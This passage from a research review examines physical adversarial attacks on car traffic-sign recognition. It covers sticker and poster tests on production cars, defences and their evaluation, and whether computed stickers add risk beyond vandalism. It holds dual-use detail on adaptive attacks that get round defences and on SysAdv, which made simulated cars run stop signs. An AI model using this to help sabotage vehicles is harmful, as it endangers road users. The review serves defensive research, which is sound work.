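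The transfer column averages results over six other detectors, and the mean of its three scores is 12.6%, compared with 39.1% per frame. Oddly, two of the attacks score higher in this column than against their own targets. If a single detector had produced RP2's average rates across the six, its score would be lower than the white-box score. RP2's 14.5% transfer score therefore probably comes from one or two detectors that missed the sign at nearly every distance, while the others recognised it at some distance. The cars showed a similar all-or-nothing pattern.

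Appearing attacks score higher when the system's memory is taken into account. Zhao and colleagues' poster made their own target detector report a stop sign in 29.1% of frames, but its SysAA, which accounts for memory, is 87.6%. Against the six other detectors, the frame rate is 31.7% and the SysAA is 64.2%. Measured by frames, their hiding attack scored about three times as high as their appearing attack in the white-box test. With memory taken into account, the appearing attack scores about twice as high as the hiding attack in that test, and five times as high when transferred to the other detectors.

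Wang and colleagues also rechecked the nested poster, which has one pattern for long range and a smaller one inside it for short range. They built an RP2 poster with and without nesting. Nesting raised the per-frame rate from 67.6% to 82.8%, but SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%. They conclude that such sophisticated designs have little practical value.

SysAA counts a false stop sign recognised at 3 m the same as one recognised at 25 m. Both light up the icon, but only recognition at 25 m gives a car time to brake. Nesting raised the success rate at 15–20 m from 66.9% to 88.3%, which could therefore matter a good deal. In Ma and colleagues' simulator tests, the car never stopped for Zhao and colleagues' poster because the detector recognised it too late.

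### Does memory explain why the attacks failed?

The team calls memory "one potential major factor" in the low success rate on real cars. The idea is plausible, but their results don't support it very well.

Spatial memory can't account for the differences between the cars. C1 has none, so it should have been the easiest to fool if memory protected the cars, but it recognized all six altered stop signs. C2 was the only car that missed any signs, even though its memory of them is perfect. Something other than memory must have allowed C1's network to recognize the signs despite the stickers.

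The theory can be partly defended, because the shortest wait in the memory test was 20 seconds and C1 could still keep a sign in memory for, say, 10 seconds. At 30 mph a car covers the last 50 m in under four seconds, so a memory that short would protect it just as well as a permanent one. The scoring may also have helped C1. An attack on a stop sign counted as a failure if the car displayed the sign before passing it, and the paper doesn't specify how long the icon had to stay on. If a brief flash counted, a car without any memory would have had nearly the same advantage as one with it.

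The team also points out that the recalculated transfer average of 12.6% resembles the 6.7% measured on the cars, but the similarity looks like a coincidence. They calculated the 12.6% for speeds of 25 to 35 mph and drove the cars at 5 mph, which gives a car five to seven times as many chances to memorise the sign. At 5 mph, with a memory time of one second, there are about 13 stretches in 30 m, and the RP2 score in the table above falls to roughly 1 in 80,000.

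C2's results are also hard to explain if the attacks succeeded only part of the time at each distance. To hide a sign on even half of all drives, an attack would need a success rate of about 95% in each of those 13 stretches. The two stickers that worked hid the sign on every drive, so either they hid it from C2 almost continuously or the formula combines the stretches incorrectly.

Multiplying the rates may well be wrong, since it assumes that success in one stretch tells you nothing about the next. The print, the light and the network stay the same throughout the drive, so a sticker will probably work in all the stretches or fail in all of them. In the extreme case, an attack with a 50% rate in each of five stretches works either everywhere or nowhere. Hiding and appearing attacks then both succeed 50% of the time, instead of 3.1% and 96.9% respectively. The true rates presumably lie in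 between, so SysHA is likely to underestimate the success of hiding attacks and SysAA to overestimate that of appearing attacks.

Another weak step is treating the share of frames in which the attack hides the sign as its chance of success over a whole stretch. Suppose a stretch lasts half a second, or ten frames at 20 frames a second, and the attack has an independent 50% chance of hiding the sign in each frame. The formula gives a 50% chance of success over the stretch. The actual chance is about 0.1% if the car memorises a sign after recognising it in one frame, and 99.9% if the car must recognise it in ten frames in a row.

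Even with these caveats, a car's memory makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to make the car detect a fake one. But the recalculated percentages are rough, and the attacks may have failed on C1, C3 and C4 mainly because the patterns didn't transfer to those cars' networks. To find out, researchers could show a car the altered sign at one distance at a time, clear its memory in between, and record where it recognises the sign.

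### False signs on two more cars

Wang and colleagues tried only hiding attacks on the cars, so their finding about appearing attacks is based on research detectors and the formula. Ma and colleagues, whose team included two of the same researchers, tested appearing attacks on two production cars in November 2025. They used their DiffSign posters, made with an image generator, to imitate a 5 km/h speed limit sign. They also tested one of the cars with an imitation "Children Crossing" sign.

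The researchers drove past each poster ten times on a sunny afternoon, with the poster either straight ahead or off to the side, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. After every run, they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, so that a false sign left over from one run would not count as a success in the next. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs.

This is far better than the hiding stickers' overall 6.7%, and it is what the memory theory predicts. But the speed limit posters had already worked in about 97% of frames on the team's own detector, so memory could have added little. A poster that works in only a third of frames would have been a better test. Ma and colleagues also argue that memory would raise their stop-sign poster's success rate at night from 47.8% of frames to 100% on a real car, but they didn't try it on a car at night.

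Tsuruoka and colleagues used retroreflective patches to hide a speed limit sign from a production car at night, but none of the printed stickers tested on the rooftop hid one.

Attacks that make a car mistake one sign for another remain untested on cars that remember earlier sign readings. Wang and colleagues note that the outcome would depend on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. If it does, an attacker trying to make a car misread a speed limit needs the pattern to work just before the car passes the sign. If the car keeps its first reading, the pattern has to work at the greatest distance, where the camera records the least detail.

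### What the university announced and what the carmakers were told

The press release from UC Irvine (2025) claims much more than the rooftop tests showed. It says that stickers on "stop or speed limit signs" can confuse self-driving vehicles, and that attacks can make signs appear out of nowhere to some of them. In the tests, no sticker hid a speed limit sign from any of the cars, and the team didn't try to make a car report a false sign. Ningfei Wang says in the release that memory makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected", which fairly describes the team's calculations, but the rooftop tests didn't show it. The release also mentions Waymo's robotaxis, which weren't part of the study.

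Wang and colleagues informed the makers of all four cars and agreed to keep the models anonymous. They don't report that any maker confirmed or fixed the problem. C2's maker may have changed its software since then, but nobody else can check without knowing which car it is. No one seems to have published a repeat of the rooftop test on newer cars in 2026, or a test of the same stickers at normal road speed.

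## Defences inside the model, and how they were tested

A carmaker can also try to make the network itself harder to fool. Researchers have tried training networks on attacked signs, filtering the images, covering suspicious patches and comparing several readings of the same scene. It is fairly easy to stop a sticker that already exists, but much harder to stop an attacker who knows about the defence and computes a new sticker to get round it.

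If a car blurs every image before classifying the sign, a sticker made of fine dots will stop working. But the attacker can add the same blur to the simulated views in EOT (expectation over transformation), and the optimisation will then move the contrast into broad bars that survive it. Yan and Yin call an attack designed around a known defence an adaptive attack. A defence tested only on old stickers may fail once someone buys a car that uses it and experiments with new ones.

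### Training on attacked signs

Adversarial training shows the network attacked images along with their correct labels. In the notation used for RP2, it looks for

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;J\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

The inner part finds the change $\delta$, within the budget $\epsilon$, that most increases the network's error $J$ on the correct label $y$. The outer part then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce that error. Training repeats both steps for each batch of images, so each attack is computed against the network's current weights.

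*DARTS* trained a GTSRB classifier this way, giving equal weight to ordinary images and to copies altered by the fast gradient sign method. The classifier labelled 96.4% of clean signs correctly. *DARTS* then computed new patterns using the trained network. Patterns on real signs produced the attacker's chosen label 2.5% of the time, down from 54.3% with ordinary training. The rate fell from 85.7% to 11.4% for patterns that started from a logo, and was 6.7% for patterns on blank signs.

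The training helped a great deal, but attacks that started from logos still succeeded over four times as often as those that started from real signs, presumably because the attacked images used in training were all made from real signs. The model gave the few successful blank signs their false labels with 99.6% confidence on average, so a confidence threshold wouldn't have rejected them. All these tests were digital.

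Small changes to every pixel are also a poor imitation of a sticker, which changes a few pixels a lot. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, trained networks on rectangles instead:

1. Slide a grey rectangle over the training image and find the position where it most increases the network's error.
2. Fill the rectangle with a pattern that increases the error further, using 30 small gradient steps.
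3. Train the network to give the correct label anyway.

They used LISA-CNN with 16 types of sign and 7 by 7 pixel squares, which cover about 5% of the image. They tested each trained network on 40 images of stop signs with digitally added RP2 stickers, computed separately for that network. Any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker.

| Training | Clean signs of all types read correctly | Stickered stop signs read correctly |
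|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 25% |
| Small pixel changes | 97.0% | 42.5% |
| Random noise, with a vote over 1,000 noisy copies | 98.2% | 62.5% |
| Rectangles, quick search for the position | 95.8% | 84% |
| Rectangles, full search | 92.5% | 90.5% |

The small-change training worked against the small changes it was designed for, so the weak result in the table probably comes from training on the wrong kind of attack. But the best defence against stickers also raised the error rate on clean signs from 1.3% to 7.5%. Drivers would encounter those errors every day, even though they might never see an adversarial sticker.

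The 90.5% is also the best result from several settings. Training with 20 gradient steps instead of 30 gave 79%. Larger patches were harder to resist. When Wu and colleagues placed a patch at random on signs of all types, a network trained with the quick search read 90.7% of the signs correctly when the patch covered 5% of the image, but 58.7% when it covered 25%. The ordinary network's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 22.5%.

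MohajerAnsari and colleagues' method, LAMDA, trains the classifier without attacked images. A vision-language model describes each type of sign in a sentence, such as "Octagonal red sign; mandatory stop." An extra term in the loss pushes the classifier's internal features to match the description of the correct sign. A second term uses the similarity between sign names to soften the training labels. The car's network doesn't need the text after training, so the method doesn't slow it down.

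LAMDA raised accuracy on GTSRB signs with RP2 patterns by only 1.9 to 5.1 percentage points, from baselines between 50% and 67%. Accuracy on clean signs rose to 99.99% on all four networks, which is suspiciously high for a dataset with so many small and blurred images. In the team's photographs of a real "Speed Limit 35" sign with printed bars, correct readings rose from 6 to 12 out of 16. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single sign, and the team left adaptive attacks to later work.

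### Cleaning up the image or the features

Compression and smoothing can remove faint digital changes, so researchers hoped they would remove printed patterns as well. Lu and colleagues tested this in December 2017, using their own altered stop signs and Faster R-CNN. They tried halving the image's resolution and then restoring its size, and they tried smoothing it by reducing total variation. The table shows how many altered signs the detector found:

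| Pattern | No clean-up | Half resolution and back | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed for one image, digital | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Computed for many views, digital | 12 of 260 | 27 of 260 | 19 of 260 |
| Computed for many views, printed | 285 of 595 | 274 of 595 | 289 of 595 |

The clean-up completely removed the effect of patterns computed for one image but had almost no effect on the printed ones. Lu and colleagues suspect that faint patterns work by adding up tiny effects from many pixels, which any disturbance can disrupt, while strong ones work because the network recognises them as shapes. A pattern that still works after being printed and photographed from 20 m away has already withstood changes much like those the clean-up makes.

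Defences have given mixed results on newer networks. In MohajerAnsari and colleagues' digital tests on GTSRB, JPEG compression raised ResNet-18's accuracy on RP2 signs by 8.7 points but lowered Swin-T's by 9.0. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.8 points and raised ViT-B/16's by 7.4. It also lowered every network's accuracy on clean signs, by 2.6 to 5.3 points. *SwitchPatch* (2025), which presents a pattern that can switch between attack goals, reports that smoothing, compression, random changes to the image and adversarial training reduced the attack's success against YOLO v5 by 0 to 23%.

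In *BlurNet*, Raju and Lipasti (2019) moved the filter from the image to the feature maps produced by the network's first layer. These maps are grids that record where simple patterns such as edges occur in the image. They noticed that RP2 stickers cause sharp spikes in these maps. Stickers computed on an unprotected LISA classifier succeeded 90% of the time. Blurring the image with a 5 by 5 pixel filter reduced this to 67.5%, while applying the same filter to the feature maps reduced it to 17.5%. But the network then misread 12.5% of clean stop signs, having misread none before.

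To recover some of that accuracy, they trained the network to produce smoother maps by itself. One version penalises the maps' total variation, the measure that attackers use to make stickers work from farther away. Another penalises the difference between each value and the average around it. They then gave the attacker the network's weights and ran RP2 twice, first in its ordinary form and then with the defence's own penalty or filter built into the attack:

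| Defence | Clean accuracy | Ordinary RP2 succeeds | Adaptive RP2 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 90% | – |
| Trained 5 × 5 blur layer | 86.3% | 47.5% | 75% |
| Penalty on differences from the local average | 84.5% | 10% | 47.5% |
| Total variation penalty | 85.6% | 17.5% | 20% |

The attack rates are for the target label that worked best for the attacker. Against ordinary RP2, the local-average penalty is the strongest defence in the table. But an attacker who knows about it succeeds almost five times as often, and the total variation penalty is the better defence against attackers who know which defence is in use.

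Raju and Lipasti call total variation the truly robust solution, but their adaptive attack may have been too weak to show this. Against a 7 by 7 blur layer, it succeeded less often than ordinary RP2 (20% compared with 30%). An attacker who knows about a defence can still use the ordinary method, so the adaptive attack wasn't the best one possible. Against the total variation defence, it also changed the image only about a fifth as much as ordinary RP2 did. A stronger attack might well succeed more than 20% of the time. The test used 40 stop-sign images with digital stickers, so the difference between 17.5% and 20% is a single image.

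### Finding and covering the patch

Another approach is to find the patch, paint over it and run the detector on the edited image. In the largest comparison, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 defences on 11 detectors, using patches that hid people rather than signs. It scored the detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses people or reports people who aren't there.

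Without a defence, the patches reduced the average score to 30.7. SAC, which uses a network trained to outline patches, raised it to 60.9. NutNet, which detects areas that differ from normal images, raised it to 76.5. PAD did almost as well at 76.1, but takes about 30 seconds per image, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels over 400 m.

The team also photographed printed patches from 3 to 9 m away. Most defences that had worked digitally still worked, but PAD fell behind many of the others because it often mistook people for patches and covered them up. This error could be even more common with traffic signs, since a sign is a small, flat area with strong colours. Covering a sticker also doesn't restore what was underneath, so if a sticker hides the 3 on a "30" sign, the 3 stays hidden when a black rectangle replaces the sticker.

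Natural-looking patches got past the defences more often. Ma and colleagues found something similar when they tested several defences against false signs they had made with an image generator. NAPGuard, a separate detector trained to find patches, left the detection rate for genuine signs at 97% but seemed to do the least to stop the false ones. Most of the other defences stopped some of the false signs, but only at high strength.

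When Zheng and colleagues designed attacks against the defences, they got past SAC easily but not PAD. They think PAD resisted the attacks because an attacker can't easily compute gradients through its large segmentation model. This protection is limited, because some attacks, such as GRAPHITE's black-box version, don't need gradients.

### A guarantee for one small patch

A certified defence proves that no patch up to a given size can change the result, whatever is printed on it. It therefore also covers adaptive attacks within its limits. PatchCleanser, which works with any classifier, provides this guarantee by classifying the sign repeatedly with different parts covered.

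As a small example, treat a stop sign as a strip of ten cells and suppose the attacker can cover any two neighbouring cells. The defender uses three masks. Mask A covers cells 1–4, B covers 4–7 and C covers 7–10, so at least one mask fully covers the sticker wherever it goes. The defence then works as follows:

1. Read the sign with each mask alone. If all the labels agree, output that label.
2. If they disagree, take each reading that differs from the majority and add every other mask to it in turn. If its label never changes, output that label.
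3. If no such reading exists, output the majority label.

Before any attack, the defender tests the clean sign with each mask alone and with each pair of masks (A, B, C, AB, AC and BC). If the network classifies the sign as "stop" all six times, the sign is certified.

Now the attacker puts a sticker on cells 5 and 6, and the network outputs "yield" whenever the sticker is visible. With one mask, the labels are "yield" for A, "stop" for B and "yield" for C. The majority is wrong. The defence tests B's label by adding each of the other masks. Mask B completely hides the sticker, so BA and BC give the same labels as they did on the clean sign, and the defender already knows that those were both "stop". B's label never changes, so the defence outputs "stop".

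No other pattern on those two cells can fool the defence. If all three readings agree, they are right, because the reading with mask B is right. If a wrong label is in the minority, it changes to "stop" when the defence adds mask B, so the defence can't accept it in step 2. If "stop" is in the minority, the defence always accepts mask B's reading in step 2, so it reaches step 3 only when the majority is right.

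*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to GTSRB images 32 or 128 pixels wide. The patch covered 2.4% of the image, equivalent to a 12 cm square if a sign 75 cm wide fills the frame. The defence used 36 masks in a 6 by 6 grid, singly and in all 630 pairs, so the model classified 666 masked versions of each image.

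With an ordinary ResNet-50, PatchCleanser could certify only 4.8% of the signs. A mask over the middle of a speed limit sign hides the digits, and one wrong reading out of 666 is enough to lose the guarantee. The team then trained the network on signs covered by pairs of the same masks, with extra weight on the centre. This raised the certified share to 60.0% but lowered accuracy on clean signs with the defence running from 96.1% to 93.7%.

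They also tested the defended network on signs with digital adversarial patches, and it read 85.7% of them correctly. But they had computed the patches for the network without PatchCleanser, so an attack designed to beat PatchCleanser might do better. The 60.0% figure is safer because it holds for any pattern on a single patch of that size.

Most of the stickers in the best-known attacks fall outside this guarantee. In the ten-cell example, the proof fails if there are stickers on cells 2 and 9, because no single mask covers both. Every reading with one mask still includes a sticker, so the defender can't be sure that any reading is right. A mask that covered a full poster would also cover the whole sign. Even a single RP2 bar may be too long for a square mask.

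The same proof can work for two separate patches, but the network then has to classify the clean sign correctly under every combination of up to four masks. With 36 masks to choose from, there are 66,711 combinations instead of 666, and the masks can hide almost a third of the image.

*PatchGuard* (2020) gets its guarantee differently, by using a network in which each feature depends on only a small part of the image. A compact patch can therefore corrupt only a few features, and the defence masks those that look corrupted. Feng and colleagues attacked it with GRAPHITE's irregular shapes on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of everyday objects. They report 17 successful examples that changed less than 10% of the image and worked in 70.9% of simulated views. This doesn't disprove PatchGuard's guarantee, which covers only compact patches, but an attacker could use other shapes.

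Certified defences also exist for detectors. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with one patch on YOLO v3, the two they tried scored 68.5 and 69.2, while NutNet scored 87.4. A carmaker would have to decide whether a guarantee against one small patch is worth the lower score.

### Comparing frames and networks

A defence can also look for disagreement between a model's outputs. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) compares the detector's output for the current frame with its output for an earlier one. If objects suddenly vanish, a second stage investigates. Otherwise the car skips that stage to save time. This should catch a patch that comes into view and hides objects the detector has already found. But stickers on a stop sign are there from the first frame, and if the detector never finds the sign, there is no disappearance to trigger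 the second stage.

Li and Velipasalar (2020), in *Weighted Average Precision*, compare the detections in each frame with those in a copy that has fewer colour levels. A large difference suggests an attack. To avoid alarms over attacks too brief to matter, the system raises one only if the difference lasts longer than the tracker keeps a lost object in memory. They tested it with YOLO v3 on digitally altered driving videos, not on printed signs.

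Requiring several frames to agree doesn't help against an attack that persists across frames. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026), patches fooled vision-language driving models for six to eight frames in a row, so a rule that requires three to five matching frames would have accepted the wrong answer.

*Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024) proposes that a car use its position to fetch past Street View images of the sign in front of it and compare them with the current image. This would fail for new or temporary signs, and against stickers that were already there when the Street View car passed.

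The check with the most relevant physical test compares the outputs of two networks on the same frame. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, run a detector alongside a segmentation network, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. An object counts as consistent if both networks give it the same label in roughly the same place. If the detector reports four objects, the segmentation network reports five and three match, the frame's consistency score is 2 × 3 / (4 + 5) = 0.67. The check flags a possible attack when the score falls below a chosen threshold.

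The three researchers, who work at Qualcomm, ran their main tests on faint digital changes to whole street scenes, and the best pairs of networks separated attacked images from clean ones almost perfectly. They also drove a test car towards a printed ShapeShifter stop sign. The sign fooled the detector, and the check flagged it in real time. However, the check can't identify the sign after flagging it. The main tests also attacked only one network at a time. An adaptive attacker would look for a pattern that makes both networks miss the sign, since the networks would then still agree.

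None of these studies reports a test in which researchers computed a pattern against a defended sign detector, printed it, and filmed it from a car at normal speed. That test would matter most to a carmaker. It should also include a clean sign and one with an ordinary sticker, to measure how often the defence rejects a sign that nobody has attacked.

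## Do adversarial stop signs add risk beyond ordinary vandalism?

Wu and colleagues' best defence against stickers made a classifier worse at reading clean signs. A carmaker should accept such a loss of accuracy only if adversarial stickers add much to the harm that vandals already do. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues doubted that the stickers do.

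### The sceptical argument

Their argument about stop signs has five steps:

1. Anyone who can put a sticker on a sign can reach the sign, and so can do anything else to it.
2. It is easier to put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. None of these takes any knowledge of machine learning.
3. These methods also work better. A computed sticker may not transfer to the car's network, but no network can detect a sign that is lying on the ground, whatever the light or the angle.
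4. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind blows signs down, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and detectors miss some undamaged signs.
5. A saboteur therefore has little reason to use a computed pattern, and a network that resists such patterns but reads ordinary signs less well may be a bad trade.

A missing sign also deprives human drivers of the warning, which a saboteur might count as a further advantage.

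Gilmer and colleagues ran no experiments, and they mainly criticised research on defences against tiny changes to images. They concede that a less noticeable attack can give the attacker better deniability or stay in use for longer. Their argument also fits hiding attacks much better than other kinds, because knocking over a stop sign can't make a car detect a "Speed Limit 45" sign, and an appearing attack doesn't need a real sign.

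### How often people damage or steal signs

Ordinary vandalism is common. In October 2026, thieves took nearly 80 signs from seven roads in Sumner County, Tennessee, in one weekend (Rafferty, *Nearly 80 road signs stolen in Sumner County*, 2026). Replacing them will cost close to $20,000, or about $250 each. That summer, someone deliberately ran over eight stop signs in two weeks in Pennsylvania (WPXI, *8 stop signs run over in Fayette County*, 2026). In Wyoming, vandalised or destroyed signs made up 11% of the signs due for replacement in 2024, and missing signs made up another 12% (Cowboy State Daily, *People Steal Wyoming's Road Signs Because They Think They're "Cool"*, 2024).

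The largest count of vandalised signs comes from *Prediction of Traffic Sign Vandalism That Obstructs Critical Messages to Drivers* (Khalilikhah and Heaslip, 2017), which used photographs of over 97,000 signs on Utah's state routes and interstates, taken from a survey vehicle in 2012. Almost 7% of the signs had some damage, and about 1,500 (1.5%) showed evidence of vandalism such as stickers, paint or bullet holes. Only 32 of the vandalised signs were stop or yield signs, probably because major roads have few of them. The survey could not count stolen signs.

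Other estimates vary widely. A field study for North Carolina's transport department found that people damage 1.3% of signs beyond repair each year. According to Iowa State University's leaflet *How Many Bullet Holes Does It Take to Kill a Sign?* (2019), "it is believed" that one in ten Iowa signs is vandalised each year. Knocking signs down is the most common form of vandalism there, followed by theft. The leaflet puts the annual cost of sign vandalism in the United States at $414.3 million, but another Iowa State University page cites a US Department of Transportation figure of over $50 million.

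### The Florida manslaughter case

On 7 February 1996, a lorry hit a car at a junction in Hillsborough County, Florida, and killed the three 18-year-olds inside. Investigators found the junction's stop sign lying on the ground. Three local people aged 19 and 20 admitted stealing many other signs in the area but denied touching this one. In May 1997 a jury convicted all three of manslaughter and grand theft, and the judge sentenced each to 30 years in prison, suspended after 15.

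In *Miller v. State* (2001), the Florida District Court of Appeal overturned the manslaughter convictions and ordered a new trial because of the prosecutor's closing argument. She had twice told the jury that a witness was "relatively certain" about the date of the thefts, when his testimony was "I believe they said the day before". She had also encouraged the jurors to judge one defendant's honesty by his eye movements. The court called the case "extremely close", and one of the three judges thought the evidence was too weak to put to a jury.

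According to the National Registry of Exonerations, prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charges against all three defendants on 21 May 2001. The court also dismissed their theft convictions after they did community service. By then, the witness had testified that he lied about the date under pressure from the prosecutor, which she denied.

Nobody established how the sign came down. One driver testified that he saw a lorry reversing towards the sign the day before the crash and found the sign on the ground when he came back after lunch. Several others said it had been down for days. The case is good evidence that a missing stop sign can kill, but not that these three defendants, or any vandal, removed this one.

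### Would a self-driving car run the sign?

In the 2023 simulations by Wang and colleagues, none of the earlier hiding attacks made a car run a stop sign. The simulated car used planning software from Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system, and speed control from openpilot, a driver-assistance system.

In tests of five pairings of an earlier attack with a detector, the attacks' average per-frame success rates ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%, but the car always began tracking the sign while it still had room to brake. At 30 mph, for example, the car needed about 15 m to stop, and YOLO v3 detected the sign with Zhao and colleagues' stickers in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m from the sign.

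The team then redesigned the attacks, calling the result SysAdv. Earlier attacks had optimised the pattern for all apparent sizes of the sign equally, but a car spends most of an approach far away, where the sign looks small. At constant speed, the time the sign spends near any one width $s$ in the image is proportional to $1/s^2$. SysAdv picks each size $s_i$ with probability

$$p(s_i)=\frac{1/s_i^2}{\sum_k 1/s_k^2}.$$

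With three sizes of 30, 60 and 120 pixels, the optimisation would use them 76%, 19% and 5% of the time, instead of a third each.

SysAdv also leaves out distances that don't affect whether the car stops in time. The pattern then has to work at fewer sign sizes, which makes it more effective at the distances that do matter. In a separate simulation, an RP2 pattern computed for sign widths of 30 to 100 pixels hid the sign in 68.3% of frames at 10–15 m, while one computed for 30 to 416 pixels never hid it there.

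The table shows how often the car ran the sign in ten runs:

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original | New size sampling only | Critical distances only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Jia and colleagues, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Jia and colleagues, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Jia and colleagues, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
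| Jia and colleagues, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Jia and colleagues, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

The average with both changes is about 72%. The 10% result also needed a total variation term to smooth the pattern. The team left out three other combinations of attack and speed because the car ran at least one clean stop sign in each. Those failures support Gilmer and colleagues' point that detectors also miss undamaged signs.

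The zeros in the "Original" column depend partly on how the car tracks signs and brakes. At 35 mph, the team tested Jia and colleagues' attack on YOLO v5 with six combinations of tracking and braking settings. The original pattern made the car run the stop sign in 18% of trials on average, and in 50% with one of the gentler braking settings. A car that brakes gently has to start braking farther from the sign, where the stickers work best. SysAdv averaged 98% across the six combinations.

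These results show that the low success rate in earlier tests was partly due to a design fault that an attacker can correct. But the attacker had full access to the detector, and the simulated car had no long-term memory for signs. A run also counted as a violation if the car overshot the stop line, which is much less dangerous than crossing the junction at full speed. If someone had removed the sign, the same car would have had nothing to detect and would presumably have run the junction every time, so the best stickers only match what a vandal can achieve by knocking the sign over.

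### Does a readable sign stay up longer?

People can still read a stop sign with a few stickers on it, so a road crew may leave it alone for months. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) notes that stickers on real signs are fairly common and don't prompt immediate removal. Many damaged signs are still standing in Utah, which suggests the same. An attacker could also make the pattern look like ordinary ageing. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) describes computed patterns that imitate natural damage, and reports that they still worked when printed on a "50" speed limit sign and photographed indoors and outdoors.

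Nobody seems to have measured how long a computed sticker lasts on a real sign, or whether it still works after months of sun and rain. Missing signs can also go unrepaired, as some of the Florida witnesses said this one had.

Even if stickers last longer, they affect far fewer drivers while few cars rely on cameras to stop. Suppose 1,000 cars a day pass a junction. If someone removes the stop sign and a crew replaces it after two days, 2,000 cars pass without a sign to warn them. If a sticker stays up for 100 days, 100,000 cars pass it. If 1% of them rely on a camera to stop and the sticker fools a tenth of those, it affects 100 cars. If 20% relied on a camera, it would affect 2,000, the same as removing the sign. These numbers are invented, but the sceptics' argument weakens as more cars drive themselves.

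### Does it matter that only automated cars are affected?

A saboteur might want to harm or discredit one company's driverless cars without endangering everyone else. Putting a sticker on a stop sign would suit that purpose better than removing the sign, since human drivers would still stop and have no reason to complain.

In a car with only driver assistance, the driver can still read an altered stop sign, so the attack does harm only if the car misses the sign and the driver isn't paying attention. If a vandal removes the sign instead, neither the car nor an attentive driver can read it.

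A driverless car has no such backup, but if it can handle a missing stop sign safely, by using a map or being careful at unmarked junctions, it should be able to handle a hidden one the same way. That is a good argument for how carmakers should design cars, but it isn't evidence that they have done so. It also doesn't cover misreadings, because caution about missing signs may not protect a car that reads a wrong instruction, such as "Speed Limit 45".

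### Can attackers copy one design to many signs?

Gilmer and colleagues stress that computing a pattern takes effort and expertise, but only one person has to do it. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) pointed out that an attacker could share a finished patch on the internet for others to print. In Wang and colleagues' rooftop tests, only one production car missed altered stop signs, but the two stickers that succeeded against it worked in every run, so copies might work on other cars of that model.

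Still, 28 of the 30 combinations in those tests failed, and someone has to visit each sign to put up a copy. Such visits don't seem to deter vandals, given that 80 signs disappeared in one Tennessee weekend, but removing a sign takes a visit too. Copying therefore makes sticker attacks easier, but not easier than theft. A carmaker could also retrain its network on a widely shared pattern and send the fix to every car, but it couldn't replace a stolen sign with a software update.

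### Is it harder to know whom to blame?

After a crash at a junction with no stop sign, investigators know that the sign was missing. If the sign is still standing and just looks worn or dirty, they may blame the car's software or an inattentive driver and never look for an attacker. This gives a saboteur an advantage, which Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge in general terms.

Adversarial stickers may not give an attacker much more deniability than ordinary vandalism does. Three people died in the Florida case, and a police investigation and a jury trial still didn't establish who or what had brought down an ordinary sign. A printed pattern might even leave better evidence, because stickers that match a published attack would be hard to explain as anything but deliberate, while someone who pulls a sign over can pass it off as a prank.

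### Could false signs cause sudden braking?

The best reason to think adversarial patterns add risk beyond ordinary vandalism is that a car could brake hard for a stop sign only its camera detects, and the driver behind would have no reason to expect it. A vandal can plant a stolen stop sign beside a main road, but other drivers would see it too. Ma and colleagues' posters fooled two production cars in nearly every run, though most people shown the designs didn't take them for real signs.

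How the car responds after the icon appears is less certain. Ma and colleagues' false stop sign stopped a simulated car, but in their tests on production cars they recorded only what the car displayed. Nobody seems to have published a test in which a printed adversarial sign made a production car brake.

Gilmer and colleagues would probably reply that carmakers have to solve this problem anyway. They found many shops selling T-shirts with speed limit signs, and a car shouldn't slow down for a pedestrian's shirt. But a carmaker could fix that error by checking whether a sign is on a person, which wouldn't help against a poster on a pole.

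### Computed pattern or plain sticker?

To find out what the computation adds, researchers would need three failure rates for the same car and sign: with no sticker, with a random sticker, and with a computed sticker of the same size in the same place. If these were, for example, 2%, 30% and 40%, the computed sticker would raise the failure rate by 38 percentage points, but a random sticker would raise it by 28, so the computation would add only 10.

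No published road test of stop-sign stickers seems to have measured all three, and the existing comparisons have mixed results. Bayzidi and colleagues found that ordinary stickers in well-chosen places did more harm than RP2's patterns, though randomly placed ones did little. In most of Tsuruoka and colleagues' simulations, computed retroreflective patches worked far more often than random ones. Outside sign recognition, *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior* (2019) compared computed patches with ordinary pictures of the object the attacker wanted the network to report. The computed patches fooled the network more often, so the pattern matters at least in general photographs.

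Etim and Szefer came close to measuring how a randomly placed sticker affects sign recognition. LISA-CNN recognized their three clean signs with 77% to 89% confidence, and their search for the most harmful position must have produced results for every other position they tried. But they don't report how often a rectangle in a random position caused a misclassification, which would have shown what an ordinary vandal might achieve by accident.

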